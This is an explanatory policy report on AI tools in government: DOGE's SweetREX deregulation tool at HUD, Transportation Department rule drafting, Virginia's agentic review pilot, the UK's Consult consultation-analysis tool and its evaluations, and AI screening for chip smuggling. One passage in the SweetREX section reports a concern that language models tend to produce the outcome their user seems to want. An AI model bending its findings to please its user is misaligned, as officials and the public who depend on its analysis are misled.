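There is a reasonable case for pushing reviewers toward deletion, because agencies usually keep rules out of habit. Virginia's regulatory office complained that, before its reforms, agencies either skipped their required four-yearly reviews or declared every rule necessary without analysis. Defaulting to deletion makes somebody state what a rule is for, but it also makes it easy to approve a bad deletion without thinking, just as agencies have kept rules without thinking. Requiring the same three sentences for either decision would have made staff think without favouring one answer.

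The short justifications also matter legally because the software uses them when it drafts the repeal. Federal agencies must give adequate reasons for their rules, and repealing a rule normally requires issuing a new one. A single sentence in a spreadsheet is a weak basis for a repeal. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions that relied on AI. DOGE, however, promised in a slide that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect agencies in court.

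A person familiar with the records raised a related worry in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*. Language models tend to produce the outcome their user seems to want, so a prompt written by people who want fewer rules may produce more findings against rules. Another slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", but HUD withheld its contents.

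### Nine criteria, some legal and some political

The guide lists nine criteria for judging whether a regulation is in "compliance". It attributes them to Executive Order 14219 and to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

| A regulation fails if it... | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| 1. lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Law |
| 2. raises serious constitutional concerns | Law |
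| 3. rests on an unlawful transfer of Congress's power to an agency | Law |
| 4. settles a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | Law |
| 5. costs private parties more than the public seems to gain | Policy |
| 6. unjustifiably holds back innovation or economic development | Policy |
| 7. places undue burdens on small or private businesses | Policy |
| 8. only repeats the statute | Drafting |
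| 9. classifies people by race, whatever the intent | Law and policy |

The guide describes criteria 5 to 7 as matters of "high-level" policy. They cannot come from *Loper Bright*, which concerned who interprets statutes. The court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Criterion 9 mixes law and policy, since the lawfulness of a racial classification is a legal question, but a plan to remove all such classifications is a policy.

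The guide presents all nine tests as tests of compliance, which makes political choices look like legal findings. A lawful regulation can fail because someone thinks it costs too much. WIRED reported that an earlier HUD spreadsheet gave each regulation a percentage for how "noncompliant" it was, but WIRED could not establish how anyone had calculated the percentages. Nobody can check a single number that combines constitutional doubts with a view on business costs, whereas a lawyer can check a claim that a statute lacks a certain provision.

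The yes-or-no column has a similar problem, because statutes often allow a rule without requiring it. A law telling an agency to keep subsidised housing safe may not require a rule about stairwell lighting, but it may well permit one. If the column shows "no", the reviewer learns only that Congress left the choice to the agency, and the default then determines whether the rule stays.

A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for a language model to apply *Loper Bright* with reasoned judgment, because the decision only vaguely describes how Congress can delegate authority. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so this assessment of their abilities may already be out of date. The vagueness is a more lasting problem, because where experienced lawyers disagree about what a statute delegates, there is no agreed answer to test a model against.

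### The claimed 93% saving

DOGE told HUD that its tools would increase output fifteenfold and save 93% of staff time. According to FedScoop, both figures were based on an expected drop in the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments on a proposed rule, from about 36 hours to 2.4.

The slide's heading reads differently: "Average Hours Required Per Regulatory Section". Analysing comments is one of four steps. For the legal team, the slide gives these hours:

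| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research what the statute requires | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer 100,000+ comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

AI therefore cuts the legal team's time from 30 hours to 1.2, a 96% or 25-fold reduction. FedScoop's totals of 36 hours without AI and 2.4 hours with it cover both the legal and policy teams. They match the slide's headline exactly, since 2.4 is one-fifteenth of 36, a reduction of 93%. The remaining 6 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it are presumably the policy team's. So 36 hours is DOGE's estimate for repealing one section from start to finish without AI.

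Two other reports support this reading. The Western Journal, citing a leaked DOGE presentation, reported that the work would take an estimated 3.6 million hours by hand. That is 36 hours for each of the 100,000 rules DOGE hoped to eliminate, which also suggests that DOGE's "rules" were really sections. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* describes the software processing more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour, which fits the slide's 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

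The former Labor Department official called the assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" and said that reviewing and analysing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. This objection is stronger against the slide than against FedScoop's version of it. Ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second per comment. Even if the ten hours cover only one section, lawyers reviewing a regulation with 50 sections would have only 18 seconds per comment.

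If the work takes weeks without AI, the baseline is too low, and a good tool could save more hours than DOGE claimed. But the figure with AI is just as doubtful, because it allows a lawyer only 12 minutes to check the summary of 100,000 comments and answer them. Both figures on the slide are guesses. They also measure staff hours, so a fifteenfold gain would not shorten the public comment period.

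Accuracy is harder to judge because the slides give no error rate. According to the Daily Beast, a staffer at an agency that tested the tool said it made several errors, and TechSpot put the complaint in its headline, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. One person's account cannot show how common such errors were; that would take a proper trial.

### The target of 100,000 rules

DOGE wanted to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of the president's inauguration. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* describes the plan, citing a presentation dated 1 July 2025. The tool would review about 200,000 rules and find about 100,000 to cut. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, agencies were to finish their own lists of rules to cut by 1 September, and DOGE would then combine them.

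The same presentation credited the tool with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps more than 1,000. The Daily Beast wrongly reported that 1,083 regulations had been deleted. A decision on a section could be to keep it, and a decision to delete it only starts the legal process.

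The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 646 deregulatory actions across the government in the year that ended in September 2025. It compares these with five significant new regulatory actions, a ratio of 129 to 1, and estimates the savings at $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's official rulebook. The rest changed guidance, policies and similar documents.

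An action can remove many sections, so these figures are not directly comparable with the target. But to delete 100,000 sections, the 218 actions would have had to remove about 460 each on average. Most of the individual changes were small. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found at least 17 deregulatory actions by 18 March that OIRA expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more. Among the largest was the Environmental Protection Agency's withdrawal of the finding on which it based its greenhouse gas regulation. More than three dozen states and localities are challenging the withdrawal in court. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the administration's 2026 plan projects larger savings, $1.5 trillion, but targets 702 rules.

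None of these totals shows what AI contributed. A person familiar with the released HUD records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish rule changes, showed whether SweetREX had led the department to repeal or write any rule. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. HUD staff evidently tried AI review on real regulations, but there is no evidence that the department adopted it.

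DOGE estimated that each section would take 2.4 hours. At that rate, 100,000 repeals would take 240,000 hours, or roughly 220 people working full time from July 2025 to the deadline. The federal government could easily have found that many people, so either the estimate was far too low or a lack of staff time was not the main cause of the shortfall. Agencies still had to choose which repeals were worth litigating, collect comments and defend the results. SweetREX can draft documents for those stages, but it cannot make litigation faster.

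### The Transportation Department and Virginia

The Transportation Department wanted to use AI to write rules as well as remove them. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how its version of Gemini could draft a proposed rule. The presenter estimated that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. The model produced a sample that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one employee recalled that the regulatory text was missing.

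The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," Zerzan told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A staffer said the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Two administration officials doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one called the claim marketing.

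This use of Gemini is also non-agentic, because an employee asks for a draft and edits it. An article in Tech Policy Press nevertheless argues that the plan would give the model the leading role in making policy. If staff have 20 minutes and are told to accept "good enough", they may never reconsider the choices built into the first draft. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the president took office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer were left to catch mistakes.

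Virginia's tool is agentic, at least in how it searches. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a pilot of AI agents to review the state's regulations, and a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, won the contract. According to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), Vulcan gathers regulations, statutes and court decisions into one database. Its agents link each rule to its statute and note whether the legislature wrote the requirement itself or left it to an agency. They might find that an agency imposes a $300 fine where the statute sets $200. Other software monitors the law for changes. The agents choose their own path through the documents, but agency officials decide what to change. In IMDA's terms, the agents have a good deal of autonomy and a narrow action-space.

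Youngkin's regulatory office reported in January 2026 that the state had "streamlined" 35.7% of its regulatory requirements. Most of that was done without AI. The figure was already 26.8% when the pilot began, and a spokesman for the governor told reporters that AI had played no part in the first 25%, according to the Royal Examiner. The state also cut the length of its guidance documents by half, almost entirely by eliminating whole documents. The AI tool had suggested shortening most guidance documents by 10% to 50%, but many agencies told the office they had run out of time to make more of the edits.

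Government Technology's *Virginia to Use Agentic AI to Power Review of Regulations* (2025) reported that the order also required agencies to use AI in their four-yearly reviews of regulations from the end of 2025. But Youngkin's term ended in January, and his successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded the order and all guidance on the AI pilot, effective 1 July 2026, in the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026). The four-yearly reviews continue under the new order.

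### Whose aims the tool serves

Vulcan co-founder Tanner Jones told Route Fifty that the company's product would help elected officials with "whatever your policy goal is". SweetREX can also serve different policy goals, since its feature list includes analysis that staff can easily modify. DOGE used it to look for things to delete, but with a different prompt it could look for statutory duties that no regulation carries out, and then draft the missing rules. An agency preparing to regulate AI could use it to find rules that assume a human decision-maker.

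AI review tools help a government carry out whatever aim the operator sets, including one that weakens its capacity elsewhere. Repealing reporting or inspection rules, for example, would leave an agency knowing less about the industries it oversees. The operator's instructions therefore matter at least as much as the model's accuracy, though supporters of AI for better governance tend to assume that officials want to govern well and lack the means.

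Outsiders can't judge those instructions without seeing them. Elliott (2026) reported in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* that HUD withheld more than 100 documents about its AI work. One document's title suggests that a DOGE official was still using a GPT model for economic analysis in November 2025. HUD withheld some of the material, including "deliberative AI input" and draft prompts, under an exemption that protects officials' candid discussions before a decision. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found no apparent legal precedent for using the exemption this way. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued to WIRED that the exemption exists so that people can speak frankly to one another, and that computers don't need that protection.

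Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw some room for secrecy because officials do not disclose every internet search they make while thinking about a policy, and refining a question to a chatbot can be part of the same process. That is a fair point about an official's private queries, but it fits SweetREX badly because its makers wrote more than 8,000 words of instructions to apply to every section of a department's regulations. Instructions like that work as a policy. No American law requires an agency to disclose that it used AI to write or repeal a rule.

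## AI analysis of public consultations in the United Kingdom: Consult

The British government has published the code and test results of Consult, its AI tool for analysing public consultations. Consult is therefore much easier to judge than SweetREX, whose makers gave no error rate.

In a consultation, a ministry asks the public questions before it decides on a policy. The government runs about 500 to 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors read the written answers, list the arguments and count how often each appears. This can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult to do most of the sorting. Unlike some tools for public deliberation, it doesn't try to help respondents reach agreement.

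### How Consult sorts the answers

*Consult*, DSIT's May 2025 transparency record for the tool, describes a fixed series of prompts to a language model, then OpenAI's GPT-4o. In its example, a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the model first adds background to the question, then classifies each answer as for or against the proposal. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each, such as "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper". It then merges duplicate themes and rewords any that take a side, so that supporters and opponents who raise the same issue fall under the same heading.

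Officials read the proposed list of themes with sample answers, and can merge, split, rename, add or remove themes. Once they approve the list, the model goes through every answer again, assigns it to any themes that fit and gives a reason. Officials can correct these assignments. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original answers.

Consult is non-agentic because its steps are fixed and its only outputs are themes, labels and counts. But the approved list of themes determines what a ministry can easily see. If no theme covers an argument, the argument does not appear in the counts, however many people made it.

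### The test at the Department for Work and Pensions

The largest test, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In the test, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions. Each reviewer saw an answer beside the themes that Consult had ticked and changed any ticks that seemed wrong.

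The test had two phases. In the first, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 answers to each question, or 17,000 in all. In the second, a single reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers.

The main measure of agreement is the F1 score. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the reviewer decides that the right themes are A, B and C. Everything Consult ticked was right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

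F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

A tool that ticked every theme would have perfect recall but low precision, and so a low F1 score. The Incubator calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the scores.

| | Consult and one reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with identical themes | 73% | 65% |
| Average F1 | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. The reviewers' corrections moved each theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. The Incubator left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Half of the checks took 19 seconds or less. In 4.5% of answers, reviewers found a point that no listed theme covered. Consult did about equally well on answers from people with and without a disability, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815.

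The numbers support the Incubator's conclusion that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### The anchoring problem

Both reviewers in each pair started from Consult's ticks, so the 0.710 measures how much they differed after correcting the same draft, not how much they would have differed if each had started with a blank list.

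Suppose two reviewers each change 27 out of 100 answers as a matter of taste, independently of each other. Each then matches Consult on 73 answers, but both leave the draft unchanged on only about 53 (0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53). Consult would appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, simply because it wrote the draft. The real reviewers matched on 65% of answers, so they probably made some of the same corrections, or made fewer changes in the first phase. The two phases are also not strictly comparable, because policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases.

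The result rules out the possibility that Consult made many obvious mistakes, because both reviewers would have fixed them in the same way and ended up closer to each other than to Consult. But the test cannot detect a mistake that both reviewers let through because the box was already ticked. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first answer one sees.

Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed in the second phase (19,047 against 6,498). The Incubator thinks people are more inclined than Consult to include a theme. Anchoring could also produce this pattern, if reviewers hesitated to untick themes that looked plausible. Since a missing theme is harder to notice than a wrong one, Consult may have missed more themes than the reviewers found.

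The evaluation's annex shows that the scores depend heavily on test conditions. Consult also sorted answers that people had submitted to three questions through a campaign website. In the first phase it scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. Much of the increase probably came from changes in the themes or the reviewers. The low first-phase scores also show that reviewers were willing to overrule Consult often, so anchoring can't have been overwhelming.

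A blind comparison would settle much of this. One group of reviewers would assign themes to a set of answers without seeing Consult's suggestions, and another would correct Consult's suggestions for the same answers. The difference between the two groups' results would show how much the suggestions anchor reviewers, and the agreement among the blind reviewers would give a fair baseline.

The closest comparison for Consult itself is a small test that the Incubator completed in November 2024. Two policy advisers assigned themes to 200 answers to each of three questions, apparently from scratch, and a senior adviser set the correct themes. Consult's themes matched the senior adviser's 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The advisers also made procedural errors on about 2.5% of the answers, such as skipping one or entering a theme in the wrong place, while Consult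 made none.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a larger blind test of a similar tool. The evaluation compares the tool's themes with those of people who had not seen its output, and separately with those of researchers who corrected its output.

| | People worked without seeing the tool's themes | People corrected the tool's themes |
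|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,098 | 720 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference is in precision. People who did not see the tool's ticks left out roughly three in ten of the themes it chose, while people who saw the ticks removed only about one in 25. Some of those reviewers may have accepted wrong themes, and others may have recognised correct themes they would have missed on their own, which is a real benefit of the tool. The answers also came from different sources, since paid crowd-workers wrote and labelled more than nine in ten of the blind answers, while the corrected ones came from a driving-test consultation and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. The difference between 0.75 and 0.93 is therefore an unreliable estimate of anchoring, but it is reason enough not to treat the higher score as a measure of accuracy.

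The Department for Transport also tested whether the tool agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. It used kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On the eight crowd-worker questions, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. On the one blind question that two of the department's own researchers both coded, the researchers had clearly higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.77 between them and 0.60 for the tool. That comparison covers only 50 answers, but it suggests the tool can match casual readers more easily than trained analysts who have worked out a shared list of themes.

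### Scotland and the water industry

Consult's first live trial took place in Scotland, during a government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked every answer from more than 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and that the F1 score between Consult and the reviewers was 0.76. Only one person reviewed each answer, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers agreed with each other. In an earlier test on another consultation, the F1 score between two reviewers was 0.81.

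The themes kept almost the same order after the reviewers' corrections, but on one question the top two changed places. Consult assigned 318 answers to theme A and 277 to theme B, while the reviewers assigned 250 to A and 329 to B. This swap barely affects the average, but it would change what a minister is told when asking for the public's main argument.

Consult also did badly at recognising answers that did not fit the list. It labelled 47 answers "Other", while reviewers used the label 793 times. The reviewers were partly responsible, as they found approving the themes exhausting, and it got no easier with practice. When they later rechecked the answers they had labelled "Other", they often found that Consult's original long list had covered the point. They advised other departments to change the list less.

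The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult on a much larger scale. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The announcement also compares how often Consult agreed with "one or both" groups (almost 83%) with how often the groups agreed with each other (55%). This comparison favours Consult, because it could match either of two groups and each group could match only one.

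The Independent Water Commission (2025) describes a smaller role for Consult. It reports that campaigns supplied about 48,000 of the 50,114 responses. Staff used Consult to find themes in written answers that followed the commission's questionnaire, while policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. This division of labour seems sensible, since people choose whether to respond to a consultation and the most common view may not be the most informative. The Department for Transport warns its officials not to treat the share of responses that mention a theme as a measure of public opinion.

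The savings must come from checking only a sample of the responses. Checking all 50,000 at 19 seconds each would have taken the experts more than 260 hours, rather than 22, even if each response contained only one answer. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer, but they weren't ready to trust results that nobody had checked. DSIT's transparency record mentions unresolved legal concerns about whether officials who rely on AI have properly read and considered every response.

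The Department for Transport handles this by having officials compare the list of themes with a random sample of answers. Its calculator gives a suggested sample of 120 answers when there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of answers. The chance that such a sample misses a particular theme is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%, so the chance that it misses any of the 15 is at most about 3%. The method is much weaker for rare arguments. If one answer in 1,000 pointed out a dangerous flaw in a proposal, a sample of 120 would include such an answer only about 11% of the time. The department's tool therefore looks separately for rare points that might matter, which it calls "golden insights".

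### A waitlist after the first trial

In May 2025 the UK government announced the Scottish trial in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Humphrey is its name for a group of AI tools for civil servants. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to use Consult in his department "very soon". The government estimated that Consult could save 75,000 days of work and £20 million a year across 500 consultations, or 150 days per consultation. These savings appear to be the whole estimated cost of analysing the consultations by hand, with nothing subtracted for checking.

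DWP then used Consult for its full consultation, after a final check of 3,400 answers gave an F1 of 0.849. Officials also used it on a call for evidence about digital inclusion, which had 800 respondents. Demand later exceeded the capacity of the Incubator for AI. In July 2026 the UK government's *Consult* (2026) invited civil servants to join a waitlist, ahead of a full rollout across government planned for 2027. By September, according to the Incubator's project page, *Consult*, the team was turning away new consultations while it tested the tool on a small number of live ones.

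Consult has therefore influenced real policy work, but it is not yet in routine use, and its full rollout will come at least a year and a half after it was first announced. A shortage of staff time is a more likely cause of the delay than reluctance or computing limits, since departments want the tool and sorting the water responses took two hours and cost £240. As of May 2025, engineers were loading each department's data by hand, and each department had to sign an agreement and complete its own data protection assessment. In Scotland, an engineer updated the themes after each round of comments, and reviewers still wanted more of the engineers' time.

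The Department for Transport used its own tool rather than wait for Consult. By the end of 2025, it had used the tool on four live exercises with about 200,000 responses in total. It estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of handling a medium-sized consultation.

### Why the government ended Redbox

Another Humphrey tool, Redbox, had more users than Consult but did not last. It was a general assistant that summarised documents and drafted briefings, and 5,330 officials used it at its peak. DSIT's *Redbox* explains that civil servants previously had no approved language model for sensitive material, and that the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT.

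Then technology companies began to include secure assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot, in software that departments already paid for. The Incubator stopped developing Redbox, released its code and moved its engineers to other projects. The minister Ian Murray wrote to a parliamentary committee that several closed pilots "are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The government also closed Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, but kept Consult.

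One version of Redbox survives at the Department for Business and Trade. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department renamed it and replaced the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs. One tool checks the clarity and evidence of papers before they go to ministers.

Forethought warned that new models can make the software built around older ones unnecessary. But Redbox became unnecessary because the government could get a similar product from its existing suppliers. Consult is harder to replace because it includes an official procedure for approving themes and correcting labels. If a general assistant eventually does the same job, the reviewers' corrections will still be useful for testing it. The Department for Transport found that it had to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests whenever it changed models.

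### The planning pilots in local councils

Local councils have a similar problem when they write local plans, which set out where homes and businesses may go. The joint planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire worked with the University of Liverpool to develop a separate tool, PlanAI, which matches comments to policies in the draft plan and summarises them. In its first trial, it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that had taken officers 18.5 hours. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government then paid £45,000 to test it with five more planning authorities, as described in the ministry's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

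MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but only for one part of the process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and repeating the analysis until the output was usable. For a job as small as the first trial, this would take longer than doing the work by hand. It makes more sense for a large consultation such as Greenwich's, where the authority had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan.

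Accuracy depended partly on the councils' own documents. In Greenwich, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. At first, some reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. MHCLG advises officers to treat the output as a good first draft, but neither of its accounts includes an error rate.

Greater Cambridge also let respondents refuse AI summarising. About 5% did so in its latest local plan consultation, and officers analysed their comments by hand. For everyone else, the service has been using a tool that summarises each comment as the person submits it and lets them correct the summary before it reaches the council. A summary can anchor respondents too, but they know what they meant, so they are better placed to correct it than an official with 19 seconds per answer.

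## Tracking AI chips and data centres

Tracking AI chips is harder than sorting answers that people want the government to read, as Consult does, because some chip buyers try to hide what they have. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for tracking them. BIS is a small Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology and investigates companies that export it without permission. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

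Chips are still much easier to track than software. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can send it abroad in an afternoon and keep the original, whereas a chip can only be in one place at a time. Only a few companies make advanced chips, as Aguirre noted when he proposed caps on compute. A large AI project needs many thousands of them, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Selling the chips, shipping them and powering the buildings all leave evidence, such as invoices, customs forms and new power lines.

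BIS has to use this evidence to learn who bought the chips, where they are now and who uses them, since customers can rent chips over the internet. Much of that work depends on ordinary inspections and paperwork, and AI could help with each part.

| What BIS has to find out | Sources that need no AI | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips | Licence applications, sales and shipping records | Linking names across records and flagging suspicious orders |
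| Where the chips are | Inspections, company reports, location signals from the chips | Finding data centres in satellite images |
| Who uses them remotely | Data-centre operators' checks on their customers | Tracing a customer's owners through company registers |

### The smuggling cases of 2026

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Days later, agents arrested three more people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers,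 worth about $170 million, was not going to China.

There is probably more chip smuggling than investigators have found. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). American policymakers are also looking into Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

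Both March cases allegedly involved false paperwork that would have passed a check for completeness. Catching it means comparing the forms with other records, which takes a lot of reading.

### How a screening tool would work

A screening tool would start by working out which names refer to the same organisation. For example, the software company Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting chip-design tools without a licence. BIS said the company had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations. Penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Language models are well suited to this step because they can read company registers, websites and shipping papers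 in several languages and quote the passages that link two names.

The tool would then compare each order with known warning signs. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) lists signs including a buyer with no history in the business, payment from a company not named in the shipping papers, and a data centre without the power or cooling for the chips it has ordered. One exporter charged in 2025 showed several of them. Its owners had set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question, and it had failed an end-use check, a visit in which officials check whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be.

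Finally, the tool would score each shipment and pass the suspicious ones to an investigator, with the relevant documents attached. The tool remains non-agentic as long as a person decides whether to visit a buyer or detain a shipment.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Suppose companies send 100,000 shipments of controlled chips abroad in a year, and smugglers divert 100 of them. A screening tool catches 90 of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 legitimate shipments. Investigators then have 2,088 flagged shipments, of which only about 4% were diverted. False alarms far outnumber real cases because legitimate shipments are so much more common than diverted ones.

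A tool would still be very useful if only 4% of the shipments it flagged had been diverted. Investigators who chose shipments at random would find one diverted shipment in every 1,000 visits, while those who followed the flags would find one in every 23.

The number of visits limits how many diverted shipments BIS can find. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Suppose it could use a quarter of them, 460, for flagged chip shipments. The table shows how many diverted shipments it would find if investigators chose flagged shipments at random and every visit to a diverted shipment exposed it.

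| Arrangement | Flags | Checks | Diverted shipments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, random checks | none | 460 | 0 or 1 |
| The tool described above | 2,088 | 460 | 20 |
| A tool that catches all 100 | 2,098 | 460 | 22 |
| A tool that wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 1,089 | 460 | 38 |
| The original tool, twice as many checks | 2,088 | 920 | 40 |

With the original tool, investigators find 20 diverted shipments and never reach 70 others that it flagged correctly. If the tool flagged every diverted shipment, they would find only two more, because most visits would still go to honest buyers. Halving the false alarms helps almost as much as doubling the number of visits. Investigators would do better than these figures if the tool ranked shipments by how suspicious they were, or if an analyst could quickly rule out false alarms from a desk. Both improvements depend on good records, because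 an honest start-up and a front company can look alike on a customs form.

The calculation also assumes that BIS knows how many diverted shipments the tool misses, which would be very difficult to measure. In the example, 10 of the 97,912 unflagged shipments are diverted. BIS would need about 9,800 random visits to find one, more than five times its total for the year. Testing the tool on past cases would take less work, but it would only measure how well the tool recognises smugglers who resemble those already caught.

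### The nearest working example

The US government is applying the same idea to imports. In August 2026 the office of White House trade adviser Peter Navarro named more than 40 countries with a high risk of illegal transshipment, in which importers avoid tariffs by disguising goods from a country such as China as another country's products. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) presents the accompanying AI tool as already in use, but Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* describes officials as still working on it. The evidence supports an announcement, and perhaps a pilot, but does not show routine use.

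Success in enforcing tariffs would not guarantee success in tracking chips. Imported goods pass through American ports, where officers can open the container. A diverted chip may leave the United States legally and be rerouted months later in a country whose customs records BIS cannot search. A tool that screened only American export records would miss that rerouting.

### BIS's software, staff and budget

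Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sponsors chip-export legislation, describes BIS as poorly equipped to adopt such tools in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). His letter of 6 May calls the agency's core technology, software and databases "antiquated" and describes staff "buried in paperwork". He urges BIS to buy commercial software that maps relationships between companies and flags unusual trade.

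His main example concerns missing data. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained millions of chip components made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a company called Sophgo. BIS learned of this only after a firm that takes chips apart for commercial clients discovered it and alerted TSMC, which told BIS. Better software would not have helped, because BIS did not have the evidence. A subscription to the firm's reports would probably have been more useful than an AI model.

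The case also shows how much BIS depends on companies reporting what they find. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. If companies become reluctant to talk to BIS, it will lose information that no screening tool can replace.

Senator Banks asked which investigative and data-analysis tools BIS uses, which suggests that even someone closely involved in export controls did not know. BIS describes its officers, investigations and penalties in its annual report but does not mention using AI in its own work. It may have tools that it prefers not to publicise, but nothing in the report suggests that its decisions depend on them.

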